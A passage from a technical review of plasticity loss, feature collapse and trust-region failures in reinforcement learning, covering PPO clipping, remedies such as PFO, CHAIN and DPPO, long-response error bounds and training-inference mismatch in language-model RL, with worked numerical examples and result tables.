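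Pulling weights toward their starting values also has the best record in on-policy RL, where the agent learns only from data that its recent policy produced, as in PPO. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that several remedies from other settings failed there, and some did worse than no remedy. Regenerative methods, which include this pull toward the start, worked consistently. However, small agents start from random weights. Pulling a language model toward random weights would erase its abilities, so any equivalent would have to pull toward the pretrained model, which may already have lost some plasticity.

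Normalisation is meant to keep signals in a range where units can learn. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Normalise-and-project also rescales the weights to their original size at intervals, which stops the effective learning rate from decaying. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's agents, layer normalisation mainly prevented the value predictions from diverging, and the agents still lost some plasticity. Combining layer normalisation with resets worked worse than resets alone at all three levels of observation noise.

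Kumar and colleagues added a penalty, $\sigma_{\max}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2$, that shrinks the largest singular value of the feature matrix and raises the smallest. When agents learned from a fixed dataset, the penalty improved a standard Q-network on all 16 Atari games, with a median gain of 74.5%, and a more advanced method on 11 of the 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. When agents gathered their own data, it raised one agent's median performance by 20.6% and lowered another's by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty treats a symptom. Prakash and colleagues had more consistent success in both supervised and RL tasks by combining high feature rank with a penalty on large weights.

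### How far these networks resemble language models

The clearest difference between the older agents and language models trained with reinforcement learning is bootstrapping. GRPO with verifiable rewards trains on the outcomes of complete rollouts, which is closer to the Monte Carlo returns with which Kumar and colleagues saw no collapse. PPO with a value network can bring some bootstrapping back, but many language-model runs don't use it, and bootstrapping is the best-supported cause of rank collapse in the older agents. Language-model runs also usually discard each batch after a few updates, so they don't keep retraining on early experience from a large buffer.

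The effect of network size is harder to judge. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney found that networks with plenty of spare parameters became better at new tasks, which is encouraging for language models with billions of parameters. However, Sokar and colleagues gained little from making a Q-network four times wider. The effect probably depends on size relative to the difficulty of the task, so a digit-labelling problem gives little idea of how much spare capacity a language model needs for years of successive training.

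Most of the early agents had no normalisation between layers and used ReLU units, which can die completely. Language models normalise throughout and often use smooth activation functions, so completely dead units should be rarer in them. Liu and Mou give this as a likely reason why ReDo barely helped their small language model. But that model still lost plasticity under abrupt changes, as did their four-layer digit network, which had layer normalisation and used neither bootstrapping nor replay. Juliani and Ash found that plasticity loss was pervasive in on-policy agents when the environment changed, and Moalla and colleagues saw features collapse in the policies of PPO agents.

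## Why does PPO's clipping fail when features collapse?

The performance of PPO agents can collapse suddenly, even though PPO clips its updates to keep the policy from changing much between one batch of data and the next. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to an assumption behind clipping, that an update made for one state (the situation the agent is in) hardly affects what the policy does in other states. The assumption is reasonable while different states produce different features, but it fails when the features collapse.

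### How PPO agents collapsed

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds per setting. The networks were small, with three convolutional layers followed by a layer of 512 units for Atari, and two layers of 64 units for the robot tasks. The policy and value networks shared no weights.

The experimenters mainly varied the number of epochs, which are the passes PPO makes over each batch before it collects a new one. They used 4, 6 or 8 on Atari and 10, 15 or 20 on the robots. An Atari batch held 1,024 steps of play in minibatches of 256, so going from 4 epochs to 8 raised the gradient steps per batch from 16 to 32. Adding epochs is PPO's counterpart to raising the replay ratio. Varying the clip limit was less useful, because collapse did not come steadily sooner or later as the limit rose.

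In every task, the pre-activations of the policy's last hidden layer (the values that enter its activation functions) grew during training. The feature rank, here the number of directions that hold 99% of the variation, declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot settings (four tasks, each run with ReLU units and with tanh units). Capacity loss, the error that remains after a checkpoint trains on random targets, rose in both networks, and in the policy it rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks.

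More epochs made the pre-activations grow faster and the rank fall sooner, but agents with the standard four epochs also collapsed on *Phoenix* and *NameThisGame* when trained long enough. On *Phoenix*, that meant a run of 200 million steps instead of the usual 100 million frames, so an ordinary benchmark run may end before the problem appears.

On *Gravitar*, a game with sparse rewards, the value network's rank collapsed before the policy did. On *Phoenix*, however, its rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so removing the value network, as GRPO does, would not be enough to rule out this failure.

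### The same behaviour in every state

Unlike policies in an entropy collapse, the failed Atari policies acted almost at random, and in the same way in every state. The reason lies in the output layer, which computes a score for each action before its softmax:

$$z(s)=W\phi(s)+b$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the feature vector, $W$ the output weights and $b$ a constant bias. If every unit in the last hidden layer is dead, $\phi(s)$ is zero in every state and only $b$ remains.

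Average entropy can't reveal such a failure. Suppose one policy chooses evenly between actions 1 and 2 in half of all states and between actions 3 and 4 in the other half. A second policy chooses evenly between actions 1 and 2 everywhere. Both have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, in every state, but only the first policy's action probabilities depend on the state. To detect this dependence, Moalla and colleagues measured how much the action probabilities varied across states. This variance fell to zero in the collapsed Atari agents.

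An entropy bonus would not repair such a policy, because its actions are already random. The Atari agents trained with a small entropy bonus throughout and still lost the ability to make different actions likely in different states.

### Why an update on one state moves another

Clipping applies to each state-action pair separately. When it sets the gradient from one sample to zero, gradients from other samples still change the same weights.

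The output layer shows how large this side effect can be. Suppose the agent took action $a$ in state $x$ with advantage $A$, and the current probability ratio there is $r$. Leaving out the bias and the layers below, one gradient step on that sample changes the action scores in another state $y$ by

$$\Delta z(y)=\eta\,A\,r\,\big(e_a-\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\,\big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $e_a$ is a vector with 1 for action $a$ and 0 for the rest. State $y$ enters only through the last factor, the dot product of the two feature vectors. If the vectors are perpendicular, the product is zero and the step leaves $y$ alone. If they are collinear, meaning that they lie along the same line, the step moves $y$ as well, by more when $y$ has the larger features.

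When the features span hundreds of directions, an update on one state can have little effect on many others. When only one unit remains active, all feature vectors are collinear, and so are the output-layer gradients. Every sample in the batch then moves the policy in every state along the same line, including states where clipping has already set the gradient to zero.

Moalla and colleagues isolate this in a toy policy with two actions and a single feature. The following numbers illustrate their argument. The feature is 1 in state $x$ and 2 in state $y$. Action 1 has a positive advantage in both states, its probability starts at 0.5 in both, and the upper clip limit is 1.2, so each state's gradient should stop at a probability of 0.60. If $d$ is the difference between the two actions' weights, then

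$$\pi(a_1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad \pi(a_1\mid y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}}$$

Training alternates between the two states in small steps, and updates on both increase $d$ from zero. The probability in $y$ rises faster because its feature is larger. When $d$ reaches 0.203, the probability in $y$ is 0.60 and clipping sets that sample's gradient to zero. The probability in $x$ is still 0.55, so updates on $x$ continue until it reaches 0.60, at $d=0.405$. By then the probability in $y$ has risen to 0.69, a ratio of 1.38.

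Nothing pulls $y$ back during this, because clipping only removes a gradient. It adds no opposing gradient when updates on other samples push the ratio past the limit. The overshoot also grows with the feature's value. If the feature in $y$ were 5, the probability there would end at 0.88, a ratio of 1.77, even though the updates on $x$ had stopped at their own limit.

A negative feature causes a different problem. If the feature in $y$ is −2, raising the probability of action 1 in $x$ lowers it in $y$, and vice versa. The gradient from $y$ is stronger, so at first the probability rises to 0.60 in $y$ and falls to about 0.45 in $x$, although action 1 was better than expected in both states. The gradient from $x$ then lowers the probability in $y$, which restores the gradient that clipping had removed there, and the two probabilities stay near those values. With a feature of −1, the two gradients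 would be equally strong, and the probability would make no lasting gain in either state.

A ReLU layer can't output negative features, so a policy with one surviving ReLU unit can overshoot but can't have this tug of war. With tanh units, both problems can occur.

### Evidence from the training runs

The probability ratios in the full-sized agents fit this account. Around the collapse, the average of the ratios below the lower clip limit dropped far below that limit. Moalla and colleagues compared the largest violations in each run with the quality of the features at those moments. They found no significant relation between the two while the features were rich. The ratios became extreme only when the features were very poor, which on Atari meant a single-digit rank. In some robot runs, the ratios moved towards zero or infinity before the collapse.

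After a collapse, the ratios return to the permitted range because the policy has almost stopped changing. A monitor that tracked only the share of clipped samples could therefore show a normal value for a policy that had failed completely.

Moalla and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which poor features make gradients collinear, the policy moves further than clipping should allow, and these uncontrolled changes damage the features again. The toy example strongly supports the first half of the loop, since it proves that collapsed features can make clipping fail. The second half is less certain, because the toy example keeps its features frozen, and in the real runs the features and the ratios deteriorated at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show which caused the other. How the decline begins is still an open question. The loop doesn't explain it, because the ratios showed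 no link with the features while the features were still rich.

It is clearer why learning stops at the end of the process. Normally a PPO agent raises its clipped objective from about zero over the gradient steps on each batch. In the failing agents, this gain shrank towards zero as the policy stopped varying across states. Their entropy was high and their capacity loss was rising, which points to lost plasticity rather than a lack of new actions to learn from. When all the features are zero, the gradient for the output weights is also zero, and dead ReLU units pass no gradient to the layers below, so only the output bias, which is the same in every state, can still learn.

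### Limiting how far the features move

If clipping fails because it restrains only the outputs, one remedy is to restrain the features as well. Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), which Moalla and colleagues introduced, adds this penalty to PPO's loss:

$$L^{\text{PFO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t\big\lVert u_\theta(s_t)-u_{\text{old}}(s_t)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $u_\theta(s_t)$ are the pre-activations of the last hidden layer in the policy being trained, and $u_{\text{old}}(s_t)$ are those of the policy that collected the batch. The penalty uses pre-activations because they can still carry a gradient when a ReLU unit is dead. A second version applies the penalty to the earlier hidden layers too.

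The researchers did not tune the strength of the PFO penalty. They chose the power of ten that made it roughly as large as the clipped objective, and tested it on the tasks where collapse had been worst. PFO reduced the growth of the pre-activations, the number of dead units and the capacity loss, and it raised the feature rank. The probability ratios also moved less far outside their limits. On *Phoenix* and *NameThisGame*, with three epoch settings and five seeds for each, no run with PFO collapsed, and the best scores rose slightly. PFO also made the collapse less severe in the longer *Phoenix* runs with four epochs.

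This is good evidence that the movement of the features contributes to the collapse, since PFO changes neither the rewards nor the clip limit. It is weaker evidence for the collinear-gradient mechanism, because the penalty also slows the growth of the pre-activations and keeps units alive. PFO looks better suited to preventing collapse than to reversing it. It penalises any change in the features, so it should do little to separate features that are already collinear. Its reference also moves with every batch, so it slows drift without limiting how far the features can move in total.

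Two changes that require less computation had mixed results. The first was to have the policy and value networks share every layer except their output layers. In *Phoenix* and *NameThisGame*, where rewards are frequent, sharing lowered the highest ranks but prevented the most extreme collapses and kept the ratios closer to their limits. In *Gravitar*, where rewards are sparse, the rank of the shared features collapsed completely, and performance collapsed with it. Hiding 90% of the rewards in *Phoenix*, to test whether sparse rewards were responsible, made sharing harmful there too. A value network trained on few rewards apparently learns poor features, which the policy then has to use.

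The other change was to reset Adam's running averages after every batch or to make the average of squared gradients adapt faster. Both versions reduced the pre-activations and raised the rank on Atari, and in some cases they improved scores, but they did not reliably prevent collapse and did badly on *Gravitar*. Old optimiser state may therefore worsen the problem, but it isn't the main cause.

### Churn in networks that have not collapsed

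Updating a network on one state can change its policy in another long before the features collapse. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call this churn, meaning a change in the network's output for inputs outside the current training batch. They cite an earlier finding that a single update to a common value-based agent changed the preferred action in about 10% of stored states.

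Their argument about PPO splits the probability ratio into two steps. Suppose a state's own updates have taken the policy from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to $\pi_{\text{mid}}$, and an update on other states then takes it to $\pi_{\text{new}}$:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{mid}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{mid}}(a\mid s)}$$

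If the first ratio is 1.15 and churn contributes a factor of 1.10, the product is 1.265, which exceeds a limit of 1.2. PPO does not check the churn factor on states outside the current minibatch, so the violation can go undetected. On this view, clipping always allows some small violations, and collapsed features make the problem much worse.

Tang and Berseth propose a remedy called CHAIN, which penalises the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy one update earlier on a separate batch of reference states. This addresses the interference more directly than PFO, which compares features on the training batch. CHAIN reduced policy churn and improved PPO on most of the simulated control tasks they tried. They also found that churn was greater in larger policies. The table gives the final scores of enlarged networks after 10 million steps, averaged over six seeds.

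| Network | Task | PPO | PPO with CHAIN |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 4 times wider | Ant | 3,014 | 4,917 |
| 4 times wider | Humanoid | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| 4 times wider | Walker2d | 3,795 | 4,668 |
| 4 times deeper | Ant | 2,778 | 3,760 |
| 4 times deeper | Humanoid | 3,489 | 4,091 |
| 4 times deeper | Walker2d | 2,846 | 3,243 |

These gains show that churn is worth controlling, but higher scores alone can't show that fewer trust-region violations caused them, because a penalty on policy change can also help by making learning smoother.

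Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, connect churn to plasticity through the neural tangent kernel $K$, which describes how training on one input changes the output for another. For squared error, with $\eta$ as the learning rate, one step changes the vector of errors $\mathcal{E}$ approximately as follows:

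$$\mathcal{E}_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta KS)\,\mathcal{E}_t$$

where $S$ selects the inputs in the current batch. Take two inputs whose gradients have length 1, an error of 1 on the first and none on the second, and a learning rate of 0.1. If the gradients are perpendicular, a step on the first input cuts its error to 0.9 and leaves the second correct. If the gradients are identical, the same step also puts the second output wrong by 0.1.

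Tang and colleagues argue that the two problems reinforce each other over a series of tasks. Networks tend to fit each task with a simple solution that correlates the gradients for different inputs. The kernel loses rank, churn grows, and the network begins the next task with gradients that are already more correlated. They saw churn rise as plasticity fell, but their explanation for the cycle is more an argument than a proof. Reducing churn throughout training improved performance across 24 continual RL environments and beat related methods in most of them. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* starts from the same diagnosis but changes the architecture instead, mixing a fixed, parameter-free pathway into each learned layer.

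### Later tests and larger networks

Moalla and colleagues say they studied relatively small networks without normalisation layers, weight decay or memory, and did not test Transformers, the architecture behind language models. Later work supports the finding that PPO can fail in long runs, but it is less clear about the mechanism.

In the longest of these tests, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026, *Calibrated Partial Resets*) trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO for 400 million steps and changed the friction of the ground every 20 million. Standard PPO reached high scores and then collapsed, ending with an average score below zero. The share of dormant units rose throughout, and rose faster after 200 to 300 million steps, when performance also began to decline. Fully resetting little-used units did not reliably prevent collapse. Pulling each unit only part of the way back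 to a random starting value, more strongly if its gradients were small, prevented collapse in all 15 runs. These results depend on how large a drop counts as a collapse, and with the most lenient threshold, two of the full-reset methods had none either.

PPO also struggled when the environment's physics changed gradually in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), which suggests that clipping alone may not keep learning stable under continual drift. Neither experiment establishes that collinear gradients caused the problem.

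The clearest complication comes from walking robots. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (*Mind the Phase*, 2026) doubled the number of PPO epochs from 5 to 10, much as Moalla and colleagues had done, but feature rank rose instead of falling. In networks with layer normalisation and residual connections, it rose by roughly 25%, while the reward for a good gait did not improve. Rank also rose in plain networks without normalisation, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

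How the learning rate was set may matter more. Tommaselli and colleagues adjusted it to keep the KL divergence of each update near 0.01, whereas Moalla and colleagues held it constant. Adjusting it this way slows all updates when the policy as a whole moves too far, including movement that clipping misses. The over-trained runs by Tommaselli and colleagues also lasted only 1,000 iterations, so a later decline is possible. Either way, extra epochs don't always lower the rank, and a rising rank doesn't show that a policy is improving.

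Language models differ from all these agents in size and architecture. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one sampled token gives only a noisy estimate of how far a distribution over a large vocabulary has moved. Updates from different agent episodes can also interfere with one another. The collinear-gradient argument doesn't depend on size, though. A language model also computes its token scores from a final feature vector, so the same failure could occur if those vectors became nearly collinear across contexts.

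## Do trust regions hold when language models are trained with RL?

Trust regions can fail in language models even when the features have not collapsed. The vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens, so the probability ratio of one token is a poor measure of how far the whole policy has moved. Responses can be thousands of tokens long, so tiny differences can add up. The program that generates the rollouts also computes slightly different probabilities from the program that trains on them, even when both use the same weights.

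### What one token's ratio leaves out

A common measure of the distance between two next-token distributions is total variation (TV), half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across the vocabulary. It equals the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* relates it to PPO's ratio $r$:

$$D_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|r(y)-1|\,\big]$$

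PPO checks $|r-1|$ only for the sampled token, so it estimates this average from a single draw.

Suppose an update lowers the probability of the most likely token from 0.90 to 0.75 and multiplies the probability of every other token by 2.5. The total variation (TV) distance between the old and new distributions is 0.15, whichever token is sampled. But PPO applies its limit, here 0.2, to $|r-1|$ for the sampled token. This is 0.17 for the most likely token, which is sampled 90% of the time, and 1.5 for any other token, so the same update is within the limit for most samples and far above it for the rest.

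The error depends on how probable the token was to begin with. In the table, the reward favours the rare token and penalises the common one.

| Token | Before | After | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO with a limit of 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 5.00 | 0.0004 | clips |
| Common | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 | does not clip |

The common token has moved 375 times as much probability, yet PPO stops only the rare one.

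This makes it hard for a model to learn an unusual but successful step. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with probability 0.08, which can rise by only 0.016 under a limit of 0.2. A rise of 0.4 would need a limit of about 5, which would not restrain increases for a token that starts at 0.8. *BandPO* instead limits the divergence and calculates the range of ratios this allows for each starting probability. With a KL limit of 0.1, the token at 0.08 could rise to about 0.25. The method outperformed GRPO on mathematics with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and reduced entropy collapse.

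Clipping also doesn't limit large ratios when a penalised token has become more probable, and the gradient from such a token grows with its ratio. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model without a KL penalty to the starting model, and GRPO collapsed partway through. Capping the ratio at 3 for penalised tokens kept training stable. Clipping can be necessary even when it affects few tokens. In the same experiments, it affected only about 1% of ratios, but plain policy-gradient runs without it drifted into trivial answers that earned a reward for correct formatting.

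### Limiting the change in probability

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* replaces the ratio test with a divergence test. Its method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), removes a token's gradient when the divergence at that position exceeds a threshold $\delta$ and the update would push the token's probability further from its old value.

Storing the full distribution for every position takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats the vocabulary as two options, the sampled token and everything else. The TV is then just the change in the sampled token's probability. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, show that this amounts to a ratio limit that widens for rare tokens:

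$$|r-1|\le\frac{\delta}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

With $\delta=0.1$, the common token in the table has a limit of 0.11, so the method stops its fall well before 0.75. The rare token has a limit of 1,000 and can rise freely. With a larger threshold of $\delta=0.2$, a value that Yao and colleagues use to plot the method, the common token can fall to 0.70. No token then has a tighter limit than under ordinary clipping at 0.2, so any advantage must come from looser limits on rare tokens.

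The two-option version still measures only the sampled token's change in probability. If that token rises from 0.01 to 0.025 while the model's most probable token falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the measured change is 0.015, a tenth of the true TV. A second version also tracks the 20 most probable tokens, but it performed about as well as the two-option version, so this underestimate may matter little in practice.

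The DPPO researchers tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy on these problems. DPPO came close, while methods with no trust region collapsed, even at the very low learning rates usual for language models.

The researchers then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise one of the failing methods. It was enough to block updates that had lowered a penalised token's probability by at least 0.5, which made up at most 0.5% of all updates. When they raised the cutoff to 0.8, the collapse returned. However, any fall of 0.5 or more gives a ratio of 0.5 or less, which ordinary clipping would also block. The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models need a trust region, but not that divergences define one better than ratios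 do.

Larger runs provide better evidence for using divergences. These runs used about 13,000 mathematics problems and models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, in five configurations. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper clip limit and scored higher on competition problems, while the baselines often became unstable or collapsed. Much of the gain probably comes from how DPPO treats rare tokens. In a separate test, GRPO learned substantially faster when the clip limits were removed only for tokens with a probability below 0.1.

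Like clipping, DPPO never pulls the policy back. To correct this, Yao and colleagues multiply each gradient by a weight. For an update that moves away from the old policy, the weight is

$$w=1-\frac{|\pi_\theta(y)-\pi_{\text{old}}(y)|}{\delta}$$

With $\delta=0.2$, a shift of 0.1 halves the gradient, and a shift of 0.3 gives it a weight of −0.5, which reverses its direction. They report better stability and faster learning across several model sizes and architectures.

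### Why long responses weaken the guarantee

Small changes in token probabilities are much more dangerous when they all go in the same direction, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If the new policy gives every token 1.001 times its old probability, a response of 4,096 tokens becomes 60 times as probable. If changes of the same size go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the response's probability typically changes by a factor of only about 1.07.

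PPO corrects the probability of each token given the text before it. It doesn't correct for how likely the new policy would be to write that earlier text. Trust-region theory deals with this by limiting the resulting error:

$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_{\text{roll}})=L(\pi_\theta)+\text{Error}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected reward, $\pi_{\text{roll}}$ is the policy that generated the rollouts, and $L$ is the improvement predicted from those rollouts. If $L$ is larger than the greatest possible error in that prediction, the update is certain to increase expected reward.

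The classical bound on the error is

$$|\text{Error}|\le 2T(T-1)\big(D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}\big)^2\le T(T-1)\,D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$$

where $T$ is the length of the response and $D^{\max}$ is the largest divergence at any token in any context. The choice of token at position $t$ can differ by $D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}$, and the context can already have drifted by up to $t-1$ times as much. The error at each position depends on the product of the two, and adding up all positions gives the square of the length.

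Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work through a response of 4,096 tokens with a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 per token. The reward can't exceed 1, but the classical bound allows an error of 1,677. At 100 tokens, the same formula gives 0.99. They derive several tighter bounds:

| Bound | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
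|---|---|---:|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Context drift measured by KL | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| Whole-response KL | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Whole-response TV | $T$ | 4.1 |

The second bound is smaller because KL divergence adds up over tokens, while TV grows at most with the square root of KL. The last two bounds use a single number for how much the distributions over complete responses differ. They help when a few tokens differ a lot and most hardly differ, so the example assumes a KL of just 0.01 for the whole response.

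Li, Liu and colleagues describe the result as the first meaningful guarantee for long responses. But in their example, the best bound is four times the maximum reward, so it can't show that an update helps. If nothing else changed, the largest TV at any token would have to fall from 0.005 to about 0.0012 just to lower the bound to 1.

They also argue that limiting the average divergence isn't enough, because a rare context can have a large divergence and barely affect the average. The average can miss a large maximum, but the error can still be small when it does. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound on the error of four times the summed average TV when the maximum reward is 1. This bound doesn't depend on the worst token, but it is also demanding. Over 4,096 tokens, the average TV would have to stay below about 0.00006 for the bound to fall below 1.

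### Discarding whole responses

Token-level clipping can't satisfy bounds that depend on the token where the sampler and trainer policies differ most, because it removes terms from the loss without bringing the policies closer together. It can even leave the largest ratios unclipped. If the sampler gave a penalised token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900, and PPO keeps the whole gradient. Masking such tokens removes that gradient, but the rest of the response is still conditioned on a token that has very different probabilities under the two policies.

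Trust Region Masking instead discards the whole response if the KL divergence at any position exceeds a threshold. It divides the remaining gradients by the original batch size so that the surviving responses don't gain extra weight.

The guarantee holds only if the divergence stays below the threshold in every context the policy can reach, in which case the mask removes nothing. Once the mask starts rejecting responses, the original guarantee no longer applies. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe two practical uses for the mask. A low acceptance rate is a sign that the policies have moved too far apart, and discarding the worst responses removes the most destructive gradients. They suggest keeping acceptance above 70%.

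Masking also discards long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the limit, about 90% of 1,000-token responses are kept, but only 37% of 10,000-token responses are. This could teach a model to avoid long reasoning. Variants of the method adjust for length to reduce the problem.

In runs with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, training was less stable with PPO clipping than with reweighting tokens by their ratios. Masking responses with a maximum KL above 0.05, or an average above 0.001, kept training stable. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 kept it stable only when used together. The successful limit on maximum KL is 500 times the value in the theoretical example, so these runs support masking as a practical filter but provide little evidence about the guarantee.

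### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Large RL runs use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to compute gradients. Both use the same formulas and weights, but they order the operations differently and sometimes use different precision. Computer arithmetic rounds after each step, so the order affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

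The resulting difference in token probabilities is called training-inference mismatch. It is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. A rounding error can cause the router to send a token to a different sub-network, which can change the probabilities sharply.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) is the clearest test of how this affects training. The researchers built VeXact, a rollout program whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. It uses the same model code as the trainer and always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. They compared it with vLLM, a widely used rollout program, in runs with one gradient step per batch and no PPO clipping.

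When vLLM generated the rollouts, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. When VeXact generated them, the same model kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and a score of 0.534. The runs differed only in the rollout program, so rounding differences alone can make training fail.

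The next test used GRPO on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. GRPO needs the token's old probability for the bottom of its ratio, and developers can get it in two ways:

- The trainer can recompute the probability. In this run, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665.
- The rollout program can pass on the probability it used. Reward in this run fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely.

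With VeXact, the two values are identical, and reward stayed around 0.93. Runs with other random seeds and a second model family gave similar results.

Recomputing the old probability fails because the ratio then leaves out the distribution that produced the tokens. The usual KL estimates stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps of that run while reward was already falling, so a monitor based on them would have missed the problem. The second approach uses the right old probability, but the trainer still computes each update with its own arithmetic. Early in a test run, 17.3% of the changes in token log-probability went in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

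Recomputing probabilities also destabilized training in the DPPO experiments. When the researchers measured divergence from recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's, their stable method collapsed. They found that the sampler's probabilities were enough for stable training, but GRPO still declined with those probabilities in the VeXact comparison. The difference may come from DPPO's divergence test, but the models and training settings also differed.

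Algorithmic corrections can do nearly as well as removing the mismatch. The best combination weighted each token by the ratio of the trainer's old probability to the sampler's, capped that weight, and rejected responses whose total mismatch was too high. It tracked the VeXact run closely, but the researchers could judge it against VeXact, a reference most developers lack.

### Does the mismatch grow during training?

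In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that the mismatch rose sharply around step 300, when validation accuracy collapsed. If mismatch were only rounding error, it might have stayed about the same throughout the run. The gradients had also been growing. Useful gradients should shrink as a model fits its training problems, so the researchers interpret the growth as noise.

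Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low but slowed early progress. The researchers therefore designed a schedule that starts at the higher rate and uses response length as a warning sign. The average response had jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 by around step 100. Their bound on gradient error grows with the square of response length, so tripling the length can raise the bound ninefold.

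The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals, each 1.8 times the step number of this jump, until it reaches a tenth of the original rate. This kept the mismatch low and improved peak accuracy in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The results show that the size of the updates affects the mismatch, but not why. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that late in training the weights enter sharply curved regions of the loss surface that amplify rounding errors.

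Part of the gap can also come from old weights. To save time, some systems keep generating rollouts with an earlier copy of the model while training continues. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources exactly:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical difference}}$$

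Here $q$ is the sampler's probability for a token, $p_\theta$ is the trainer's current probability, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the trainer would compute with the sampler's weights. In the reported runs, the numerical part stayed about constant, but the policy lag grew because each biased update moved the trainer further from the sampler and made the next update more biased.

This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the runs used models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and lasted only 40 steps, ending long before the point where the larger model had collapsed. They do show that a remedy for one source can fail for the other. One correction, which subtracts the sampler's average gradient direction at each position, matched the 46.5% accuracy of normal training when the sampler used low-precision numbers, but reached only 12.2% when it used old weights.

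### How much damage the mismatch usually does

Collapse isn't inevitable. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, and even the uncorrected runs finished slightly better on average than the original models.

They describe the mismatch as a shift $\varepsilon$ in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If $p$ is the trainer's probability for a token, the ratio of that probability to the sampler's is

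$$k=p+(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}$$

A shift that doubles a token's odds gives a probability ratio of about 1.1 if the token starts at a probability of 0.9, and about 1.8 if it starts at 0.1. A fixed cap on the ratio therefore acts mainly on tokens the model is unsure about, even when the underlying disagreement is no larger for those tokens. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the shifts stayed close to zero. Mixture-of-experts models had many more extreme shifts, largely because the two programs chose different sub-networks.

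Their correction caps the shift instead of the ratio. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, over three training runs.

| Model | Before RL | No correction | Whole-response masking | Capped shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 28.93 | 30.99 | 31.15 | 34.78 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.21 | 35.83 | 36.10 | 37.16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.84 | 68.26 | 68.68 | 69.88 |

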